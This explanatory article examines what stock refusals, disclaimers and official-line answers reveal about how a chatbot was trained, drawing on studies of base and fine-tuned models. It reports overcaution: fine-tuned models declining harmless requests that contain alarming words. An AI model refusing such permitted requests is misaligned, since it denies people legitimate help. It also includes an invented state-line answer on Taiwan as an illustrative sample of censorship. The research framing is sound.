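# Canned refusals, disclaimers and official phrasing as evidence of how an AI model was trained

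## What an answer's wording is taken to show

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They decline some requests in set phrases, add standard cautions to other answers, and reply on certain political topics in the words of a government or a company. Users, journalists and researchers often take this stock wording as evidence of how the developer trained the model, because they have few better clues. Anyone with an account can read the answers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the public knows little about how companies build and safeguard most of the advanced models.

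Three invented answers to the question "Is Taiwan a country?" illustrate the kinds of wording at issue. No model produced them.

- A refusal template: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- An answer with a boilerplate disclaimer: "As an AI, I have no political opinions. Taiwan has its own government, army and currency, though few states recognise it diplomatically."
- An official-line answer: "There is only one China, and Taiwan is an inalienable part of it. The Chinese government firmly opposes separatism in any form, and reunification is the shared wish of the whole nation."

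A refusal template is a set phrase with which a model declines. A boilerplate disclaimer is a standard caution or self-description that accompanies an answer, as in the invented example. An official-line answer states a government's or company's position in that body's characteristic wording. Models also deflect, avoiding a question without openly refusing, for instance by changing the subject or sending the user to official channels. Deflection is hard to count because it has no fixed wording.

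Real answers often mix these cues. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evasive answers of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, into explicit refusals and "template-like" positive answers about China. Its example of an explicit refusal also includes a boilerplate self-description, "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses".

Researchers who count refusals by the thousand need simple rules, and those rules differ on what counts as a refusal. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a list of 22 phrases as a quick first signal and flags any answer that contains one of them. The list includes "sorry" and "i cannot", but also "as an ai" and the word "illegal". The disclaimer answer about Taiwan is a refusal by that test, although it supplies the facts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a stricter rule that requires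 a clause explicitly declining all or part of the request; a lecture, a redirect or a safer alternative does not count on its own. Only the refusal template meets this stricter rule, and neither rule catches the official-line answer.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship, an explicit refusal to discuss a topic, from soft censorship, the silent omission of a viewpoint. An answer that gives the official line on Taiwan and omits the fact that Taiwan governs itself would fall under soft censorship. But the paper defines censorship as deliberate restriction, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether anyone intended the omission.

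### Where an answer takes shape

A developer trains a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses the most text and computing power. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve those predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions. After a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, because web pages contain both patterns.

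Fine-tuning, often called post-training, covers all later training that shapes how the model answers, and it turns a base model into a chat model. In one method, the developer collects requests, pairs each with a suitable reply, and trains the model to reproduce the replies. For dangerous requests, the suitable reply is a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides such replies into a refusal statement and a supporting rationale, as in "I can't help with that" followed by a sentence about the harm that could result.

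The other main method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses ratings. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. In some variants, a written set of principles replaces much of the human judging.

If a model learned a stock phrase from example answers, a person or program put the phrase in the training set. If it learned the phrase from ratings, nobody need have written it. The model may have produced the phrase on its own, and the phrase became more common because raters liked answers that contained it. Example answers can also come from another company's model. A model trained on another model's outputs is called a distilled model, and it can pick up phrases that nobody at its own developer chose.

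After training ends, a system prompt and an output filter can also shape what the user reads. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. An output filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces its text.

### The inference and its rivals

The inference under test is that a developer deliberately trained in a behaviour during fine-tuning if the answer is nearly the same on every attempt, does not read like ordinary web text, and appears only when the user raises certain topics. This reasoning has some force because pretraining text comes from millions of authors who disagree and phrase things differently, so a model that only continued such text should vary too. A sudden change of tone on one subject also looks like a deliberate choice.

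Comparison with other models can strengthen refusals and stock phrasing as evidence of how a model was trained. Naseh and colleagues use the term "local censorship" for cases where one model restricts its answers on a topic and a reference set of other models does not, and they attribute such cases to the policies of the model's owner. They conclude that design choices "during training or alignment" likely shaped R1's behaviour, but do not specify the stage.

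Other sources can produce the same signs, and pretraining text is the hardest to rule out. In December 2023 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain why its chatbot Grok had declined a request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy", as The Hindu reported. Some users suspected that xAI had trained Grok on code from OpenAI, the competitor that makes ChatGPT. Igor Babuschkin, a researcher at xAI, replied in a post that the Daily Dot printed that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and Grok had accidentally picked some of it up. Many readers did not believe him. xAI had an interest in that account, and distillation from ChatGPT would have produced the same sentence, so the episode doesn't show how Grok learned it. The mechanism he described is still sound. Once users have posted one company's refusal template often enough, it becomes ordinary web text in the next company's pretraining data,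 so checking whether a phrase reads like web text becomes a weaker test every year. Government statements and state media also enter pretraining data through the web, so an official-line answer may come from there.

A system prompt can change a model's tone on chosen topics within minutes, without any training. In *Position*, a paper on how governments and companies can misuse the methods that developers use to make models safe, Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe how Grok's political answers shifted after Musk announced that he would "fix" some of them, and trace the shift to apparent changes in the system prompt.

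Output filters produce the most uniform wording, since the software can insert the same sentence each time. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. A filter is the likely explanation, because the model had already written the answer. Users can't see this replacement when a filter acts before the text reaches the screen.

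Even when an answer's wording does come from fine-tuning, it can mislead readers about the method and the motive. In 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which described the behavior of text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned model from OpenAI. Asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied, in almost the same words, that there was no one answer, while the base model's replies varied. Janus attributed the template to RLHF, partly because it seemed that RLHF should narrow a model's answers in this way, and dozens of people heard the explanation over several months without objecting. Then credible sources told Janus that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. OpenAI later described the method as fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers to which labellers had given the highest score.

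So the template suggested the right stage of training but the wrong technique. It is also poor evidence of intent, since a developer is unlikely to want evasive answers about insects. Janus first guessed that the model had learned an inclusive formula for controversial questions and was applying it to a question that only resembled them.

A model's behavior can also be deliberate without coming from fine-tuning, because a developer can choose or filter pretraining text to keep a subject out. Ball and Hackemann rank this as the most costly and most fundamental way of controlling what a model produces.

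### Wording and behaviour

People who argue from stock phrases tend to confuse whether fine-tuning produced the wording with whether it produced the underlying behaviour of declining or holding a position.

A reader may correctly trace a refusal template to a company's example answers and still not know why the model declines. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, makes a similar distinction between source-level issues, such as whether a fibre on a coat came from a particular carpet, and activity-level issues, such as whether the wearer broke into the house. Establishing where the fibre came from does not establish that the wearer broke in, and the Regulator warns that confusing the two levels can mislead a court.

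An answer's wording and the behaviour behind it can come from different stages of training. For example, a base model might already avoid a topic in uneven, varied language, as some untuned models do, and fine-tuning might then teach it one polite formula for every refusal. Fine-tuning would explain the formula but not the tendency to refuse. The reverse can also happen. Pretraining text might contain a government's stock sentences about a disputed territory alongside many other accounts, while the developer's raters reward only answers that take the government's side. The model would then have learned the sentences in pretraining, but fine-tuning would have taught it to answer only with them. An observer who recognised the sentences as state media prose and blamed the pretraining text would correctly identify where the wording came from, but would miss the role of fine-tuning in the behaviour.

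### Measuring the strength of the evidence

Forensic experts express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, and the same measure suits stock phrases. It compares how probable the wording is under two rival explanations of the behaviour:

LR = P(wording, if fine-tuning installed the behaviour) ÷ P(wording, if pretraining installed the behaviour)

The explanations must exclude each other, so "installed" needs a strict definition. Pretraining installed a behaviour if the base model already shows it to a similar degree, and fine-tuning installed it if it appears only after fine-tuning. A behaviour that is rare in the base model but common in the chat model fits neither definition, and no cutoff ratio would classify it neatly. System prompts and output filters could also explain a behaviour, so an observer has to rule them out or compare them separately.

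The ratio acts on whatever the reader believed beforehand:

odds after seeing the wording = LR × odds before

If a reader starts undecided, at even odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them at 50 per cent, because the wording is equally probable either way. A ratio of 2 makes the odds two to one for fine-tuning, or about 67 per cent, and a ratio of 20 makes them twenty to one, or about 95 per cent. The Regulator's verbal scale for experts uses weaker wording than these percentages might suggest. An expert whose ratio is between about 1 and 3 should tell the court that the observations do not help to decide between the two explanations, and one whose ratio is between 10 and 100 should use only the phrase "more probable".

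Suppose that models whose refusals come from fine-tuning use a set phrase in 80 refusals out of 100. That figure alone is not evidence of fine-tuning, because the ratio also depends on how often refusals that come from pretraining use the phrase. If they use it in 40 cases out of 100, the ratio is 2; if they use it in 4, the ratio is 20. People who argue from stock phrases usually emphasise how typical the phrase is of fine-tuned behaviour and omit how often it appears in refusals that come from pretraining.

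The probability that fine-tuning is the source depends on both the likelihood ratio and the starting odds, which come from outside knowledge. A reader with good reason to start at twenty to one against fine-tuning reaches only even odds after a ratio of 20. Treating a high ratio as enough to make fine-tuning probable is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given the explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Ball and Hackemann relay a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Anyone who accepts the report should start with higher odds that a Chinese chatbot was deliberately trained to refuse, though a developer might meet the requirement with a filter instead.

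An observer also should not multiply ratios as if every observation were independent, a mistake the Regulator cautions experts against. The same phrase repeated in a hundred answers is close to one observation, since a single habit of the model can produce all hundred. Uniformity and topic dependence are also not independent evidence when one rule in a filter causes both.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio depends on whether the question is about a refusal's wording or about the refusal itself. If fine-tuning puts every refusal into the same stock phrase, including refusals that the base model already made in varied wording, the phrase is about equally probable whether the model learned to refuse during fine-tuning or before it. The ratio for the behaviour is then close to 1, even though the phrase itself certainly came from fine-tuning.

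## How fine-tuning makes a model repeat set phrases

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities using example answers. The training program gives the model a request and the beginning of an example answer, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the example's next token more probable and other tokens less probable.

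### Why example refusals produce a template

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a few hundred refusals of dangerous requests. Only one or two concern counterfeit money, so the model gets little practice with the word "counterfeiting", but most open with some version of "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Training on each of these repeatedly raises the probability of the same few tokens in the same situation. The average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If nine in ten example refusals share an opening, a well-fitted model will start about nine in ten of its own refusals with it. Few different continuations follow "I'm sorry, but" in the examples, so the model produces the rest of the sentence almost automatically.

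*Refuse without Refusal* found that 1,922 of the 2,163 answers in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a public training set of safety examples, began with a recognised refusal phrase, followed by an explanation.

Entropy puts a number on how concentrated the choice of opening is. For each option, multiply its probability p by log₂(1/p), and add up the results. Take a model with eleven possible openings, one with a probability of 0.9 and ten with 0.01 each:

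- The common opening contributes 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.14 bits.
- The ten rare ones contribute 10 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.66 bits.

The total entropy is about 0.8 bits, equivalent to a free choice between fewer than two openings. If all eleven openings were equally likely, it would be log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. *Refuse without Refusal* found the same tendency in real models. On harmful and harmful-sounding requests, the entropy of the first token was lower in models whose training examples contained refusal statements than in models whose examples contained only explanations.

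Users see even less variety than the probabilities imply. Many services run their models at a low "temperature", a setting that gives extra weight to whatever is already likely. If each opening is treated as a single choice, a temperature of 0.6 raises the opening with a probability of 0.9 to more than 99 per cent. With software that always picks the most probable token, the other ten openings never appear. A hundred identical refusals can therefore come from a model that still gives some probability to several alternatives. Low variety alone does not point to fine-tuning either, since a passage memorised in pretraining also comes out the same each time.

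Matching the examples can also make a model more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example answers has no built-in bias towards uniformity. A fine-tuned model can end up too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and in either case further training can bring its variety closer to that of the target answers. On this account, a template shows that the examples were repetitive. Training on highly rated answers that shared a formula would also have been enough to make OpenAI's text-davinci-002 give its near-identical answers about bugs, without any reinforcement learning.

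### How ratings sharpen the preference

In training on ratings, the score that an answer earns is its reward. The developer wants high rewards but doesn't want the model to drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so the training also penalises distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after training on examples. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible trade-off has a simple form:

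tuned probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, all the results are scaled so that they sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

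log(tuned probability) = log(reference probability) + reward ÷ β + a constant

and taking exponentials gives the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same relation to train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This method, known as DPO, needs no separate reward model.

If the reference model assigns two phrasings equal probability but one gets a reward 0.2 higher, then with β at 0.1 that phrasing becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The split moves from 50–50 to about 88–12. With β at 0.05, the factor is exp(4), or about 55, and the split becomes about 98–2.

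An opening's final probability depends as much on its starting probability as on its reward. Suppose the opening that had a probability of 0.9 after example training receives 0.2 more reward than each of its ten alternatives, with β at 0.1. Its probability rises to 98.5 per cent, and the entropy falls from 0.8 bits to about 0.16. An opening that starts at 1 per cent and has the same reward advantage reaches only about 7 per cent. Ratings of this strength therefore mostly amplify phrases that were already common.

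*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text to unusual text. Even if no rater admires a stock phrase, a slight preference for the familiar across many comparisons could create the small reward gap that the formula then magnifies.

Researchers disagree about how far the penalty protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it prevents collapse, because an option with some probability in the reference model can never fall to exactly zero. This holds mathematically, but a user who samples a few hundred answers won't notice the difference between zero and one in a million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* counters that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, even the ideal result concentrates on few answers. *Expected Return Causes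 Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes.

Measurements on finished models suggest that fine-tuning can leave the alternatives to a favoured response with tiny but non-zero probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when fine-tuned models were asked to choose evenly among several options, more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the gap between the favoured option and its rivals exceeded 14 units on a natural-log scale, or odds of more than a million to one. The paper attributes the failure to fine-tuning for instruction following.

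### Losing variety in meaning but not in wording

In the most detailed recent measurements, fine-tuning did not make all of a model's language more repetitive, even though the formula applies to whole answers as well as to openings. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer released copies from every training stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning and in wording.

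The Think line of models was trained on about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, and lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning at that stage. The Instruct line, trained on a broader mix of sources, had lost 38 per cent at the same point. DPO then removed a further 4 points from Think and 23 from Instruct, leaving both with little more than a third of the original variety. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards kept 93 per cent. The comparison between Think and Instruct is imperfect because Instruct started from a copy of Think that had already gone through example training, but the results fit the view that training on narrow examples causes much of the loss.

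Variety in wording held steady or rose. On story prompts, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while the score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The fine-tuned models produced much the same content in different words. This is nearly the opposite of a refusal template, which suggests that general narrowing doesn't explain templates and that the repeated wording has to come from the examples or the ratings. However, none of the 15 tasks was designed to provoke refusals, so the study doesn't establish how refusals behave.

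On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78 per cent of its variety in meaning. Its answers still contradicted one another so often that Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether they reflected several stances or incoherence. Instruct's answers converged in both form and stance. A model can therefore give the same official position in different words each time, and a search for repeated sentences alone would miss it.

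### What the opening phrase does to behaviour

A refusal statement in the training examples also changes which requests a model declines. *Refuse without Refusal* measured this by fine-tuning four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 dangerous requests, changing only the replies to the dangerous requests. It then tested each model on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and two sets of harmless requests, XSTest-Safe and OKTest. The harmless requests contain alarming words, as in "How do I blow up a balloon?"

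The table shows the percentage of requests that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with. A good result is low in the two columns for harmful requests and high in the two for harmless requests.

| Safety replies in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate statement, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
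| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |

All the versions declined nearly every harmful request, even the one whose safety examples contained no refusal statement, so the statement is not what makes these models decline. Deleting it from the examples raised compliance with harmless requests from 39 to 71 per cent on one set and from 41 to 60 per cent on the other. The other three base models showed the same pattern, as did models of up to 72 billion parameters.

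Varying the statement closed between half and three-quarters of that gap. Replies in the boilerplate condition each kept their own formulaic opening rather than sharing one identical sentence, so the comparison is between ordinary stock phrasing and deliberately varied phrasing. More surprisingly, training on the cheerful prefix "Thank you for asking!", which contains no hint of refusal, produced more false refusals than training on 15 different ways of saying no. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to start with any fixed opening whenever a request resembles the dangerous examples, and then continues with a refusal. Moving the original refusal statement to the end of the reply raised compliance on XSTest-Safe from 39 to 60 per cent, which supports this explanation.

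Individual words can trigger refusals. In a further experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only to replies whose requests contained a chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", about 51 of the 256. Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88 to 72 per cent when "shoot" was the chosen word, and stayed at 88 or 90 per cent when another word was chosen. Compliance with requests containing "money" fell from 60 to 36 per cent when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42 per cent under every other choice, so only 6 points of the drop, or three of the 50 test requests, are specific to the word.

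These experiments give observers less reason to treat topic dependence as a sign of deliberate training. If a template appears whenever the user mentions shooting, the developer may have restricted the subject, or "shoot" may just have been common in the dangerous training examples.

### A refusal phrase without a clean refusal

The same training can lead a model to use the phrase and still help. In *Refuse without Refusal*, one model's answer to a question about how to shoot a goal in football began with an apology that, as an AI language model, it had no physical abilities, and then gave tips on shooting technique. A count of stock phrases would class this answer as a refusal, but a user would probably find it odd and partly useful.

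In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) counted such mixtures systematically. They asked multimodal models, which take images as well as text, 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image. The right response was to decline and explain that the evidence was missing. They compared each unmodified model with four fine-tuned versions. One learned by imitating example answers. The other three were trained with DPO, which compares preferred and rejected answers relative to a reference model; ORPO, which combines imitation with such comparisons; and SimPO, which compares answers without a reference model. The table shows the percentage of questions that each version declined when the prompt contained no instruction about refusing.

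| Model | Unmodified | Imitation | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

Imitation and ORPO, the two methods that train directly on the wording of example answers, raised the refusal rate above 80 per cent in every model. DPO barely changed the rate for InternVL3-8B but raised it to 88.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Knowing that a model was fine-tuned to refuse is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse.

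A language model that judged the answers also flagged those that combined refusal language with a substantive attempt to answer. In InternVL3-2B, these mixed answers made up at most 1.8 per cent of the total before fine-tuning, 27.9 per cent after imitation and 33.2 per cent after ORPO. Clean refusals also increased. Even if every mixed answer from the imitation version had been counted as a refusal, about 60 per cent of its answers would have been clean refusals, compared with at most 13.9 per cent before fine-tuning. None of the fine-tuned versions declined a plain request to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything.

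These questions were unanswerable rather than harmful, and Suresh and colleagues did not measure whether the refusals shared a template. But the mixed answers show that fine-tuning can teach a model refusal wording more thoroughly than it teaches it to stop answering.

### Refusals that no longer look canned

It is also easy to train a model to refuse without the set phrase. When a user asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on rationales replied that doing so "is highly illegal and dangerous", warned of injuries and deaths, and suggested professional help for problems with the home. It gave no instructions and never said that it was declining. The list of 22 phrases described earlier would count this answer as a refusal because it happens to contain "illegal", but the stricter counting rule would miss it.

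Such answers still contain some set phrases. The house answer and several of the training rationales printed in the paper use the phrase "It is important to". Removing the most recognisable template may leave a milder one that isn't on phrase lists.

Newer training methods often have the model reason about a request before it answers, and some evidence suggests this reduces stock refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models in three ways: on plain example answers, on examples that included reasoning about whether the request was safe, and with ORPO. They tested each version on 250 harmless requests with alarming wording and counted refusals by searching for set phrases.

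| Base model | Plain examples | Examples with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The fall from 36.0 to 0.8 per cent in Gemma has two possible explanations. The reasoning examples may have taught the model to recognise harmless requests and answer them, or it may still have declined some of them in words the search missed. Other results from Nguyen and colleagues rule out a general loss of caution. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, a separate safety model judged that 31.0 per cent of attempts succeeded against the Gemma version trained on plain examples, and only 7.9 per cent against the version trained with reasoning. The reasoning version was therefore harder to misuse, even though it produced far fewer stock refusals on the harmless set. However, the stock-refusal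 and StrongREJECT figures come from different prompts and counting methods, and they don't show how the reasoning version worded its refusals of harmful requests.

Neither of these text-model studies measured how often current public chatbots refuse without a template. But both show that fine-tuning can produce such refusals, or at least sharply reduce the stock ones, so a missing template can be weaker evidence against fine-tuning. In the earlier invented example, the phrase appears in 80 per cent of refusals from fine-tuning and 4 per cent of those from pretraining. Its absence would be real evidence against fine-tuning, because it is nearly five times as probable under pretraining (96 cases in 100 against 20). If newer methods cut the 80 per cent to 30, the phrase's presence would still favour fine-tuning by a ratio of 7.5, but its absence would favour pretraining by only 96 to 70, or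 about 1.4, which is too little to help on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale.

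## Whether models use these phrases before fine-tuning

The 4 per cent in that example, the share of pretraining refusals that use the set phrase, is invented. Researchers can estimate the real share from base models, since any refusal these models write must come from their pretraining text or from the prompt. Many researchers used to assume that base models would almost never refuse, because continuing web text seemed unlikely to produce refusals.

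### Refusals in three base models

In 2024 researchers tested that assumption. They took 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and gave them to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (half a billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They gave the same instructions to a chat model built on each. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

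On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful instructions, and the chat models refused 90 per cent. The team acknowledged that another group had already recorded refusals from the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 1.

The program looked only at how answers opened, so it measured stock wording more directly than refusal. The team expected it to miss some refusals, especially from base models, whose language is less regular. It could also count an answer as a refusal when it apologised and then helped. The researchers read answers by hand as a check.

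The base versions of Qwen and Gemma often refused the way a chat model does. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt. Many stated that the model did not understand the request or could not carry it out, and the team called these "incompetent refusals". Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, gave long moral explanations instead.

One possible reason is that Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Alibaba and Google trained the other two models later, so those models may have picked up the chatbot manner from ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and the team could not separate the two explanations.

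A phrase list would count both "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" and "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with an illegal act that could injure people" as refusals, but only the first resembles what LLaMA 1 wrote before fine-tuning. The moral explanation in the second is probably better evidence of fine-tuning than the apology. The team did not count how often each kind of refusal occurred, so the strength of that evidence is unknown.

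The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity associated with harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the base models refused more than 88 per cent of those requests. Suppressing the pattern nearly eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had reinforced a tendency to refuse that those two models already had. Suppressing the pattern did not have this effect in the base version of LLaMA 1, where fine-tuning may have changed more.

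Later work also found refusals in other base models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used harmful requests from a different public set, BeaverTails. Llama-3-8B refused 48.0 per cent of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2 per cent and Mistral-7B 15.6 per cent.

### Objections to the finding

Some readers of the 2024 results doubted that all three models were purely base models. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, describes using earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text and adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to it. Alibaba disclosed less about Qwen 1.5, so these readers could only suspect that it had done the same for that version. If it had, the "base" model had already been trained on examples of answering users.

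Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering can raise the share of refusals in the data even if no one adds any. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 conversations in which someone makes a dangerous request, and the other person complies in 900 and refuses in 100. If the filter deletes 800 of the compliant conversations and none of the refusals, the share of refusals rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

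LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful instructions, though neither point applies easily to it. Its web text predates ChatGPT, and its other sources, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of its training data. One critic who had blamed filtering withdrew part of the objection after considering this case.

Other readers pointed to the prompt, which for LLaMA 1 was a transcript with speakers labelled "USER" and "ASSISTANT". In most such transcripts, an assistant asked to help with a crime would plausibly decline. One reader remarked that the same model would probably predict fewer refusals from a speaker labelled "henchman".

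The team then tested Pythia, an older model whose pretraining text is public. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests. When the prompt opened with a description of an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were statements that it was unable to do the task. Pythia also produced a lot of nonsense. Even so, a short introduction changed the refusal rate so much that it is hard to give a single rate for a base model.

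Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found no instance of "as an AI language model" in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, so Pythia cannot have copied this best-known chatbot disclaimer. The team's best guess was that base-model refusals come from ordinary web text. People often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" online, and a model that continues web text will sometimes produce similar sentences. That would also explain why the older models' refusals so often cited inability.

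### What one refusal is worth as evidence

These rates can replace the invented ones in the likelihood ratio, with the chat models' 90 per cent as the numerator and a base model's rate as the denominator. The last column of the table shows where a reader who started at even odds would end up after seeing one stock refusal.

| Base-model rate | Ratio, with 90% for chat models | Probability of fine-tuning |
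|---|---|---|
| 48% (average of the three models in 2024) | 1.9 | 65% |
| 15.6% (Mistral-7B in *SafeEvo*) | 5.8 | 85% |
| 13% (Pythia, with speaker labels only) | 6.9 | 87% |
| 100% (Pythia, with the introduction) | 0.9 | 47% |

On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, an expert should tell the court that findings with a ratio of 1.9 do not help. A ratio of 6.9 is real evidence of fine-tuning, but about one in eight readers who relied on it would be wrong. When Pythia's prompt includes the introduction, the same refusal points very slightly towards pretraining.

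The figures are only illustrative, because they come from different models. The 90 per cent is an average over chat models built on Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA 1, not on Pythia or Mistral, and Mistral's rate comes from a different set of requests. A proper ratio would compare versions of one model on the same requests in the same format. Even then, the numerator would partly reflect the base model's behaviour, since each of these chat models was built from a base model that already refused.

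The rates also combine how often a model refuses with how it words its refusals. Suppose a base model refuses 60 of 100 requests and opens 48 of those refusals, or 80%, with a stock phrase. Even if a chat model used the phrase in every refusal, the phrase would be only 1.25 times as common in its refusals as in the base model's. Someone who already knew that a model had refused would therefore learn very little about its training from the wording.

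After fine-tuning, the models refused 42 more of the 100 requests on average (90 instead of 48), but an observer can't use that gap to tell where a particular refusal came from. Since both versions faced the same 100 instructions, the two averages do limit the overlap. At most 48 of the chat models' 90 refusals can be of requests that the base version also refused, and at least 38 must be, because 90 and 48 add up to 38 more than 100. So between about two-fifths and just over half of the chat models' refusals were of requests that the same model already refused before fine-tuning.

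Šekrst measured disclaimers, rather than refusals, in versions of a single model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models described earlier. She asked the model about its inner life after each stage of training and used a program to sort the answers by their wording. When asked directly, as in "Are you conscious?", the base model gave a denial 41.2 per cent of the time and the finished chat model 58.8 per cent, or 1.4 times as often. Across all the ways she phrased the questions, the base model described itself as an AI in 1.8 per cent of its answers and the chat model in 33.8 per cent, or about 19 times as often.

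The self-description is strong evidence that fine-tuning supplied the wording, but the denial alone is weak evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to deny being conscious. The comparison is rough because the base model rarely denied consciousness in the voice of an AI, and many of its denials may have been in the voice of an imagined human speaker. Fine-tuning also changed more than the wording, since claims to be conscious fell from 30 to 8 per cent on the direct questions.

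The self-description also depends on the format. Chat services wrap each message in hidden markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst left the markers out, the finished chat model described itself as an AI in 5.2 per cent of its answers, not far above the base model's rate. Someone who tested the chat model this way might conclude that it had never learned the disclaimer.

### Comparing base and chat models token by token

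Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested which words fine-tuning changed, which counting whole refusals doesn't show. They had a chat model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

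The comparison covered 1,000 questions with Llama 2 and its chat version. About 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, another 14.5 per cent were marginal, and fewer than 8 per cent were shifted. Two other pairs of models had similarly low shares of shifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank". They also included words of caution and refusal, such as "cannot", "sorry", the beginning of "apologise", and the "Remember" that opens a closing warning. Facts mostly sat at unshifted positions. In one answer, the base model's first choices included the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length.

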